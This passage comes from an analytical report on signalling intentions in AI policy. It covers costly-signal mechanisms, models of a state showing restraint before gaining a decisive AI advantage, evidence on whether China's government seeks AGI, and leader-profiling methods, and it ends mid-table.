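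Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table gives one of their examples for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example from international relations | Example from AI policy |
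|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | yes, it pays if it breaks its word | a public threat | a public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | now | no | building a nuclear base abroad | large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | later | no | maintaining the base | continued accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | now | yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

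The mechanisms explain how a signal burdens its sender, but not whether an aggressive sender would accept that burden too. For example, a testing facility is also useful to a company that only wants to find out whether its product works. Accounting for chips looks more promising, because it is a nuisance to a restrained developer but could expose an aggressive one that was secretly training a dangerous model. The value of a public commitment to test models as a signal depends on whether anyone will notice and punish a failure to test them.

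CSET also warns that signals can be very costly to senders who didn't mean to send them, and that companies may count costs differently from governments. This matters in AI because companies lead much of the innovation. One of CSET's case studies covers how they have released language models. A government might think a company lost a lot of money by delaying a release, when the company's managers thought the product wasn't ready to sell.

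Most real signals combine several mechanisms. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops costs money, and once the troops are in place, they make a state more likely to win and therefore more willing to fight.

Quek uses such combinations to explain why low-cost gestures sometimes work. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation wouldn't have helped the United States win a war, but it would have made one less costly, as a reducible cost does. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had received orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev read that report shortly before writing to propose a peaceful settlement, although he also had other alarming intelligence, including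 news that American forces were on high alert.

Quek tested the four mechanisms in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read how the threat was costly to X and how large the cost was on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

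| Mechanism | Average rating, no cost (0) | Average rating, low cost (2) | Average rating, high cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost or tied-hands cost made the threat more believable, but a low one didn't. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, since someone who meant it would have sent a bigger one. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could easily have been due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender hasn't paid yet.

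The comparison between mechanisms is less reliable than the comparisons within each one. Every threat in the "no cost" column carries no cost, and Quek assigned participants at random, yet their ratings in that column range from 3.11 to 4.45, probably because the wording differed. Reducible costs may therefore look especially powerful partly because participants rated the no-cost version so low. At the high level, reducible costs were rated about the same as tied hands.

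Participants also found cheap talk more credible than they should have under the theory. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible.

Politicians seem to respond to costly signals as well. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's mechanisms affected how resolved the members thought a sender was. But they note that there is little direct evidence that leaders understand costly signals the way the models assume. These experiments are also about whether a country will stand firm, while Tarnbrook's regulator wants to know whether a company will hold back.

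### Why promises of peace are harder to believe than threats

Yoder's article, published online in *International Theory* on 6 April 2026, compares coercive bargaining with reassurance. In *coercive bargaining*, a state wants its opponent to think that their goals conflict enough for the state to fight. In *reassurance*, it wants the other side to think that their goals are compatible. Yoder argues that reassurance is usually harder, for reasons of power, cost and ambiguity.

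A rising power's threats become more believable as it gets stronger, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing later. Its friendly behaviour becomes less reliable evidence of its goals, because even a hostile state has reason to cooperate while it is weak. In the early 2000s, China had not yet shown any significant wish to overturn the international order. But some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperating let it keep growing without provoking the United States.

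Threats and promises of peace also differ in the risk they carry for honest senders. A leader who really intends to fight risks nothing by making a public threat, because they will never have to back down, while a bluffer risks humiliation. It is hard to find a promise of peace that is as safe for honest senders. A peaceful state that gives up weapons to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to all the others, so it may decide not to disarm. Hostile states can then pass for peaceful ones more easily, because the peaceful ones aren't doing anything hard to imitate. Tarnbrook faces the same difficulty if the only convincing way to show restraint is to let a third company overtake it.

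Voters are also more likely to punish a leader for weakness than for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or didn't exist. But in a 2025 survey experiment, Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

Observers often can't tell which goal a friendly or unfriendly act serves. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States cares much less about the first two than about the others, so a China that wanted to control shipping would have an incentive to say its claims were about identity. Yoder notes that Nazi Germany reassured the Allies in a similar way in the 1930s, by claiming that its aggression was only about reuniting ethnic Germans. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, states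 want their opponents to know which issues they care about most, because they want concessions on those issues.

Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. Extremely greedy states often don't bother to pretend, because they would rather pursue their aims at once, so some hostile states reveal themselves. The observer can also make pretending less rewarding for hostile states by taking some precautions against every rising state, however friendly. In the inspection example, this amounts to lowering the aggressive company's prize from 100 towards 10.

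### Showing restraint before a shift in power

The prize could be much larger in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States were about to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well ahead of everyone else. Some people think this could give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get what it wants across every form of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it, so they ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't destroy or subjugate other countries ("trampling") even if it easily could.

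They identify two obstacles. The *power shift problem* is that a signal must be informative about a future in which the United States is much less constrained than it is today. Its current behaviour may be poor evidence of how it would act then, and a penalty that seems enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The *type shift problem* is that the sender's type may change, as Rosato warned about intentions in general, and domination may become more tempting once it is within reach. So a signal might prove that the United States is restrained today without reassuring anyone about how it would act once it could dominate others.

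#### The model

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to this situation in their appendices. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of size $m$. The rival then decides whether to start a war, which would lower each side's payoff by $c$. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers the rival's payoff by $V_B$, which is more than $c$.

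Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side loses 30 in a war, that an aggressive United States gains 100 from dominating its rival, and that the rival loses 300 from being dominated.

A restrained United States will accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to send the signal, because avoiding a war is worth 30 to it. An aggressive one will accept up to 130, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate its rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type therefore also deters the restrained type, so sunk costs cannot separate them, and neither can installment costs. With threats, the honest sender is willing to bear a higher cost than the bluffer, because the bluffer has no use for the troops it mobilises.

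This result depends on the signal costing both types the same amount. The inspectors in the earlier example separated the types because they cost the aggressive company three times as much. To separate the types here, a signal would have to cost the aggressive type more than 130 and the restrained type less than 30, and it is hard to think of one that would.

Tying hands works better, and it does so without revealing the sender's type. If the United States will lose at least 100 by using its advantage, even an aggressive United States is better off not using it. In general, the condition is

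$$V_D\le m$$

Both types will make this commitment, so the rival doesn't learn which of them it is facing or what the United States would like to do. But it doesn't need to know, because it has learned that neither type will attack.

Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands separate the types. An aggressive United States might be so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty is also large enough (at least 130 in this example), the aggressive type reveals itself by refusing to make the commitment. Reducible costs lead to similar results, because the United States loses its deposit only if it attacks.

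#### Finding a large enough penalty

It is hard to find a penalty that would still matter to a dominant country. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Other governments might have little power left to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think that America's reputation would still suffer some damage, but that this would probably not be a sufficient penalty.

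Laws can also tie a government's hands, but how tightly depends on their wording. The War Powers Consultation Act, proposed in the United States in 2014, would have required consultation with Congress before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A sudden attack by AI-controlled weapons might not meet either part of that definition.

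Patell and Guest consider reducible costs one of the more promising options, though an untried one. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, with the host expected to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But an aggressive United States might capture the chips, or have so many others by then that it didn't care about losing these. More speculatively, Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack impossible instead of expensive.

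The type shift problem adds a further condition. If there is a probability $p$ that a restrained United States will become aggressive and attack, the rival expects to lose $pV_B$ by waiting and $c$ by fighting now. So it will wait only if

$$p\le\frac{c}{V_B}$$

With the numbers above, the rival will tolerate a 10% chance. If being trampled were ten times worse for it, it would tolerate only 1%.

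Patell and Guest present this as a way the tied-hands solution can fail, but their calculation assumes that a United States that turned aggressive would attack. It wouldn't if the penalty were still larger than the gain. The formula makes more sense if $p$ is the chance that future leaders will want domination so much that the penalty no longer deters them. On that reading, the two problems make each other worse, because a shift in power can shrink the penalty while a change of leaders increases the temptation.

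#### Why the rival's uncertainty helps

So far we have assumed that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In practice, the rival may not know whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to gain one, or whether the United States would want to use it against the rival. Patell and Guest think these doubts would make restraint easier to demonstrate.

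Suppose that the rival will tolerate a 10% chance of being attacked. If the United States is certain to gain the advantage, it has to convince the rival that the chance it will then attack is no more than 10%. But if the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States would get it if so, the chance of the United States gaining it is only 20%. The rival can then tolerate a 50% chance that the United States would use the advantage to attack. A few modest signals might be enough to reassure the rival in this case, although they would be useless if the advantage were certain.

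The commitment may not need to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up within several years, it only has to believe that the United States will be restrained until then. Regular diplomacy also helps with the type shift problem, because it gives the rival fresh evidence about American aims. Private assurances are cheap talk, but Patell and Guest think they have some value, especially if officials emphasise the same goals over a long period.

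Most of the measures that Patell and Guest propose are for the American government, although private companies are building the AI. They argue that rivals may not distinguish much between the two. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved superhuman performance at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If rivals think this way, a careless company could undermine a government's signals of restraint, even if the government had no part in the company's actions.

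A signal of restraint can also lead rivals to suspect that the sender is close to a decisive advantage, which reduces the uncertainty that makes the signal effective. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they acknowledge that announcing it might make rivals think such weapons were on the way. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage. That seems plausible for a routine rule change, but less so if the United States suddenly offered to put a large share of its chips under foreign control, because rivals would reasonably wonder what it had discovered.

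## Reading official texts and institutions: does China seek AGI?

Governments seldom send signals as deliberate as the ones Patell and Guest propose. Most of what outsiders know about a state's aims comes from routine material such as plans, speeches and funding calls. The most disputed example in AI is whether China's government is trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many American executives and officials believe it is, and in 2024 a US commission called for an AGI "Manhattan Project". If that belief is wrong, the United States could start the AGI race it fears.

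### How analysts rank Chinese sources

China's Communist Party sets policy, the State Council (the cabinet) turns it into plans, and ministries and local governments carry them out. Texts from the top have the most authority but the least detail, so analysts read them alongside documents from ministries and local governments.

| Source | Example in this dispute | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
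| Leaders' speeches, and official summaries ("readouts") of meetings of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | the Politburo's reference to general AI in 2023 | short and vague |
| National plans | the AI plan of 2017, the AI+ plan of 2025, the 15th Five-Year Plan | many goals, few budgets |
| Ministry notices and funding calls | an industry ministry's call for projects with 1,024 chips | a ministry may have interests of its own |
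| Local measures | the city of Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI | local officials compete for money and borrow fashionable terms |
| Commentary in Party media | a 2023 article in People's Daily | it may explain what the leaders meant, or only what the writer thinks |

Analysts then trace a phrase from one level to the next. They check whether earlier documents used it, how Party newspapers later explained it, what ministries and provinces funded in its name, and whether the next plan repeats it with a stronger verb. If a leader's phrase leads only to small projects, the leaders may have meant less by it than foreign readers assumed.

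The intended audience matters too. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published a debate in which two invented characters disagreed about this remark. The Skeptic thought it showed that China wasn't racing, while the Believer thought Ding was trying not to alarm Americans. The Believer has a point, because Ding could have said this whether or not China was racing.

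Budgets are harder to fake than speeches, but how much a state spends also depends on what it can afford, so how it divides its money is usually better evidence of its priorities than the total.

### The meaning of 通用人工智能

Much of the dispute is about the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general", often in the sense of usable for many purposes, like a universal phone charger. A translator can choose "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". An American reader will take the first to mean a machine that can replace a scientist, and the second to mean something like a chatbot that can also write code.

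The English term is loose as well. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the words "artificial general intelligence" don't imply being better than humans at everything. People in Silicon Valley gave the term that meaning by using it that way.

The phrase 通用人工智能 appeared in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, in an item about mathematical models and theory. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders first used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the Politburo stressed developing 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" for it. The Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone else was discussing it.

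Party media often clarify announcements like this one. A couple of months later, a People's Daily article referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, which it described as systems that can do several kinds of task and are in their "early stages". This is good evidence for the modest translation, though it is one newspaper article's explanation of the phrase rather than a record of what the leaders said to each other.

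The characters 通用 ("general") also have a modest meaning in a June 2025 text from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which told its officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with "industry-specific large models". Here, "general" clearly means that a model isn't tied to one industry.

Chinese speakers who mean Silicon Valley's idea of AGI can use the English abbreviation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did so in 2025 when he called AGI a certainty and ASI (artificial superintelligence) the ultimate goal. But government drafters are less free than executives to borrow English abbreviations, so the absence of "AGI" from a plan is only weak evidence that they don't mean the Silicon Valley idea.

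### The case that AGI is a state goal

The fullest argument that Beijing wants AGI is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). Jamestown, a Washington research institute, thinks the goal was implicit in the 2017 plan and has since become explicit. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. He didn't use the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, but Jamestown thinks his plans presupposed AGI.

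Local governments were more explicit about general AI. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with backing from the city and two national ministries to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In May 2023 the city published measures that included pooling computing power and "exploring new paths" towards general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and held a competition with more than 300 teams. Another competition, in Inner Mongolia, attracted over 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai listed several branches of general AI that it wanted researchers to pursue.

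Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI again that month, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model. He called for China to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and asked for advances in basic theory as well as applications. In August, the State Council issued the AI+ plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown concludes that the Party wants both frontier research and *diffusion* (the spread of AI through the economy), and expects each to support the other.

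The local programmes are Jamestown's best evidence. The Beijing institute's stated aim goes well beyond a versatile chatbot, and two national ministries supported it. But the national evidence from 2025 is weaker. None of the passages that Jamestown quotes from Xi's speech, the MIIT meeting or the AI+ plan contains the term 通用人工智能. Jamestown connects them to AGI by arguing that "new generation AI", a standard official term, has included general AI since 2017. This assumes that "general AI" meant AGI in 2017, which is disputed. Jamestown also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 didn't mention AGI by name, although it quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan.

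Xi's call to win the advantage in AI doesn't show which kind of AI he has in mind, since he could have said the same about factory robots.

### The case that it is not

ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Much of that case is based on how ministries used the Politburo's phrase. After the 2023 meeting, MIIT included general AI in a funding round, but the projects it described were to set up data centres with only 1,024 GPUs (the chips that developers use to train AI) by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

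The larger sums also look small next to American ones, or have many purposes:

| Chinese commitment | Yearly average | American comparison | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, $140 billion over five years from 2025 | $28 billion | $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials |
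| Alibaba, $52.4 billion over three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion | $75.6 billion by Microsoft in 2024 | cloud and AI hardware |
| Third round of the state chip fund, $47 billion | not given | none | domestic chip manufacturing, for any use |

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a poorer or more cautious country would spend less even if it wanted AGI just as much. The Believer adds that Chinese companies would build larger clusters if American export controls didn't prevent them from buying the best chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several 100,000-chip clusters, but spread them across small data centres that are often partly idle.

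A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would have used about 0.1% of the million chips, so a chip shortage can't explain why the ministry asked for so few in its call. But this was only one funding round, and it took place before DeepSeek's success.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025) rely more on what Chinese advisers believe. They write that most influential advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders haven't made AGI a national priority or target, and there is no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the leaders want AI mainly to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation.

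In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". He said that they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services (Chan 2026). He also said that China does have an effort resembling the Manhattan Project, but that its aim is to make the country's own chips. Nvidia alone had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had 41% in 2025. The state can therefore concentrate resources on something it considers urgent, and its failure to do so for AGI suggests that it does not see AGI that way.

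Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes nearly the same argument as Chan's testimony, so the two should count as one opinion. It adds that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips, Beijing restricted imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government desperate to reach AGI soon would probably have bought as many of them as it could.

### The Five-Year Plan

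In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to national policy until 2030. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, such as agents and robots, and ends with the instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan contained the same phrase, so this is true only if the phrase meant something else in 2017 or the earlier plan was not consequential. One commenter on the forum post supports the second explanation, arguing that five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion and so commit resources in a way the 2017 plan didn't.

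The wording suggests a modest commitment. It is almost the same as the city of Beijing's 2023 phrase about exploring new paths, so the verb was no stronger when the idea moved from a city's measures to a national plan three years later. The plan uses stronger language about AI in general. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa notes that point after point is about how to "accelerate" the development and use of AI. He counts 52 references to AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The drafters could have used similar language for AGI if they had wanted to make it a priority.

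Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, compares the plan with the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year and doesn't mention AGI. She infers that officials see general AI as a longer-term goal. She prefers the translation "general-purpose AI", but her argument about timing works with either.

The forum post instead concludes from the same half-sentence in a 140-page document that the drafters probably didn't understand how important AGI would be. That follows only if they meant AGI. If they meant general-purpose AI, they may have understood it well and given it about as much space as they thought it deserved.

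Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the plan includes exploring the construction of "ultra-large" computing clusters. The Believer could cite this line because such clusters would be useful for training frontier models, though companies could also use them to serve millions of ordinary customers.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies are much clearer than the government about seeking AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AGI to match more than 80% of human capabilities, and argues that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and the start-up 01.AI has retreated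 from building its own foundation models.

Jamestown cites Wu's remarks as a sign that the Party and the state now consider general intelligence attainable. But Wu is selling cloud computing and needs investors, so he has his own reasons to call it attainable, and his remarks are evidence about Alibaba rather than about the Party or the state.

Inferring state support for a company's goals from official meetings is also risky. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, which the Believer took as a sign that the state supported DeepSeek's goals. The Skeptic pointed out that hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang had reportedly discussed the government's work report with Li, but the report's passages on AI were about applications such as AI-enabled phones. An earlier premier, Li Keqiang, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, but regulators later cracked down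 on the company.

Companies can also follow state policy without sharing the state's aims. Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, explains how subsidies produce this result. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when the government compares bids. Zhipu, an AI developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because it had to in order to win public contracts. An observer who saw only that Zhipu had adapted its models might think the state had ordered it to.

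The distinction between the state and the companies has limits. State-led funds have invested in Zhipu, and a government that never aimed for AGI could take control of a company that achieved it. A rival government therefore has to watch the companies even if it's sure that the Chinese state isn't racing to build AGI.

### Comparing the explanations

Richards Heuer's CIA manual includes a method for this kind of problem, *analysis of competing hypotheses*. People tend to pick the explanation they find most plausible and look for evidence that fits it, even if it fits the alternatives just as well. Heuer tells the analyst to do the following:

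1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
2. List the important evidence, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and ask how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and set aside the rows that fit all of them.
5. Read down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The most likely one is usually the one with the least evidence against it, and not the one with the most in its favour.
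6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and what future events would change the conclusion.

The table covers four hypotheses about the central government. It may be in a *state race*, putting all the resources it can into reaching AGI before the United States. It may put *diffusion first* and treat general AI as a research topic. It may be pursuing *both at once* as major goals, as Jamestown believes. Or it may want to race but be *short of chips*. In the table, + means that the evidence would be expected if the hypothesis were true, − means that it would be surprising, and 0 means that it would be neither.

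| Evidence | State race | Diffusion first | Both at once | Race, short of chips | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's 2025 call to "win the advantage" in AI | + | + | + | + | no |
| The drive to make chips at home | + | + | + | + | no |
| Long waits for chatbot licences in 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| AGI statements by DeepSeek and Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| The Politburo's 2023 phrase and the local programmes | + | 0 | + | + | weakly |
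| Interest in "ultra-large" clusters in the Five-Year Plan | + | 0 | + | + | weakly |
| Clusters much smaller than American ones | − | + | 0 | + | yes |
| "Explore" in the Five-Year Plan, no AGI in the work report | − | + | 0 | 0 | yes |
| AI funds divided among many industries | − | + | + | 0 | yes |
| The ministry's call for 1,024 GPUs | − | + | − | − | yes |
| Limits on imports of the H200 | − | 0 | 0 | − | yes |

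The first four rows include some of the most commonly cited facts, such as the licences. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months before offering it to the general public. The delay suggests that the government cares about controlling what chatbots write, which is compatible with all four hypotheses. ChinaTalk's Skeptic sees it as a sign that China isn't racing, but it also held up adoption, and Baidu could keep training models while it waited.

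The "state race" has the most evidence against it, with five minuses, compared with two for the race that is short of chips, one for "both at once" and none for "diffusion first". These totals are only a rough guide, because some rows matter more than others and several overlap. "Both at once" also does well partly because it is vague enough to fit almost any sign of interest in research or applications. It would be more useful if its supporters said how much frontier spending they expected.

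The case against a state race doesn't depend on any single row. Even if the ministry's call and the H200 limits were misleading, three minuses would remain against it. Without those two rows, though, the table would contain no evidence against the other three hypotheses and couldn't distinguish between them.

Both rows are open to doubt. The ministry's call is old and concerned one small programme. The import limits are more recent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. But a government that expected AGI to take fifteen years might sensibly give up some foreign chips now so that the United States couldn't cut off its supply later. The limits therefore reflect Beijing's beliefs about timing as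 much as its goals. They are strong evidence that it isn't in a race it expects to finish soon, but much weaker evidence that it isn't in a long one.

The scattered chips, which the Skeptic also cites, have another possible explanation too. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet their own targets, often without regard for demand. If so, the small clusters reflect local officials' incentives and don't show that national leaders rejected large ones. The new plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go.

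All this evidence is public, so the table can't rule out a secret programme whose managers wanted the published plans to look unremarkable. An analyst who took this possibility seriously would add a fifth column showing which evidence the managers could not have arranged.

ChinaTalk suggests that its conclusion would change only if the government or major investors both started centralising resources on a large scale and changed their tone in public. More specific signs would be a ministry call for a 100,000-chip cluster for general AI, or a target for general AI in the next annual work report.

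### The dialogue of 2026

In late September 2026, Xi visited Washington, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI, but they described the agreement differently. The wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
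| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has started calling all AI "super intelligence". A Chinese analyst who read the American text without knowing this might conclude that Washington had announced a policy on machines far more intelligent than people. Americans may have made the same mistake with 通用人工智能, by giving a foreign official's words the meaning they have in another debate.

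The governments also gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on the term. The White House said both leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials still write "AI". The simplest explanation is that Beijing wanted to be polite without adopting the term.

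The agreement does little to distinguish between the four hypotheses. Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A government would want to discuss those dangers whether it was racing or not. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that another purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, which they would probably have done under any of the four hypotheses.

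Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI. Bessent may be right about what the leaders said, but one side's spoken account of a private meeting is weak evidence of what the other side intends. A Chinese text that repeated the commitment would be much stronger evidence.

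## Culture and ideology as evidence of aims

Analysts who can't infer a government's aims from its plans sometimes look at the beliefs its leaders share. If the leaders all learned the same ideas about how politics works, those ideas may predict what they will want in a new situation. People study the founders and staff of AI companies for the same reason.

### The operational code

After the Second World War, American officials wanted help understanding how Soviet leaders negotiated. Nathan Leites of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, studied the writings of Lenin and Stalin. *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (Leites, 1951) sets aside their major theories and describes the rules that Bolsheviks thought necessary for effective political conduct. One rule was to push an opponent as far as possible but to know when to stop. An analyst who accepted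 this would expect Soviet leaders to back down when they met firm resistance, and wouldn't take the retreat as a sign that their aims had changed.

The method assumes that Soviet leaders believed what Lenin wrote. But every ambitious official had to quote Lenin, so believers and careerists produced similar texts.

Leites's rules applied only to Bolsheviks. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, turned them into general questions that any political leader has to answer. Some are philosophical, such as whether politics is essentially harmony or conflict, and how much control a person can have over history. Others are about means, such as when to act and how to limit risks. George warned that a leader's answers are only one influence on their decisions. The answers also depended on the analyst, who had to piece them together from speeches, writings and biographies.

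### Scoring a leader's verbs

In the 1990s a group led by the political scientist Stephen Walker replaced much of this interpretation with counting. In their method, the Verbs in Context System, a coder looks for verbs that describe somebody doing something to somebody else, and notes whether the actor is the speaker's own side ("self") or anyone else ("other"). The coder then scores the action as −3 for punishing, −2 for threatening, −1 for opposing, +1 for supporting or appealing, +2 for promising, or +3 for rewarding.

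The basic index measures how friendly the speaker thinks other actors are. It is the share of positive actions among those attributed to others, minus the share of negative ones:

$$P_1=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n_++n_-}$$

Suppose a president says five things about a neighbouring country:

| Sentence | Actor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "They sent doctors after the flood." | other | +3 |
| "They promised us cheap gas." | other | +2 |
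| "Their parliament supported the treaty." | other | +1 |
| "Their navy threatened our fishermen." | other | −2 |
| "We oppose their claim to the island." | self | −1 |

Three of the four actions by others are positive, so the index is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The index ignores how strong each action was, though a second index averages the scores. The last sentence counts towards a matching index for the president's own strategy. It also counts towards an index of control, which is the share of all the actions that the speaker attributes to their own side, here one in five, or 0.2.

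In *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, Dyson and Parent (2017) used software to score more than a million words that Vladimir Putin spoke about foreign policy between 2000 and 2016. They compared him with eleven mainstream leaders and five leaders of "rogue" states, such as Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il.

| Index | Putin | Mainstream leaders | Rogue leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
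| Friendliness of others | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
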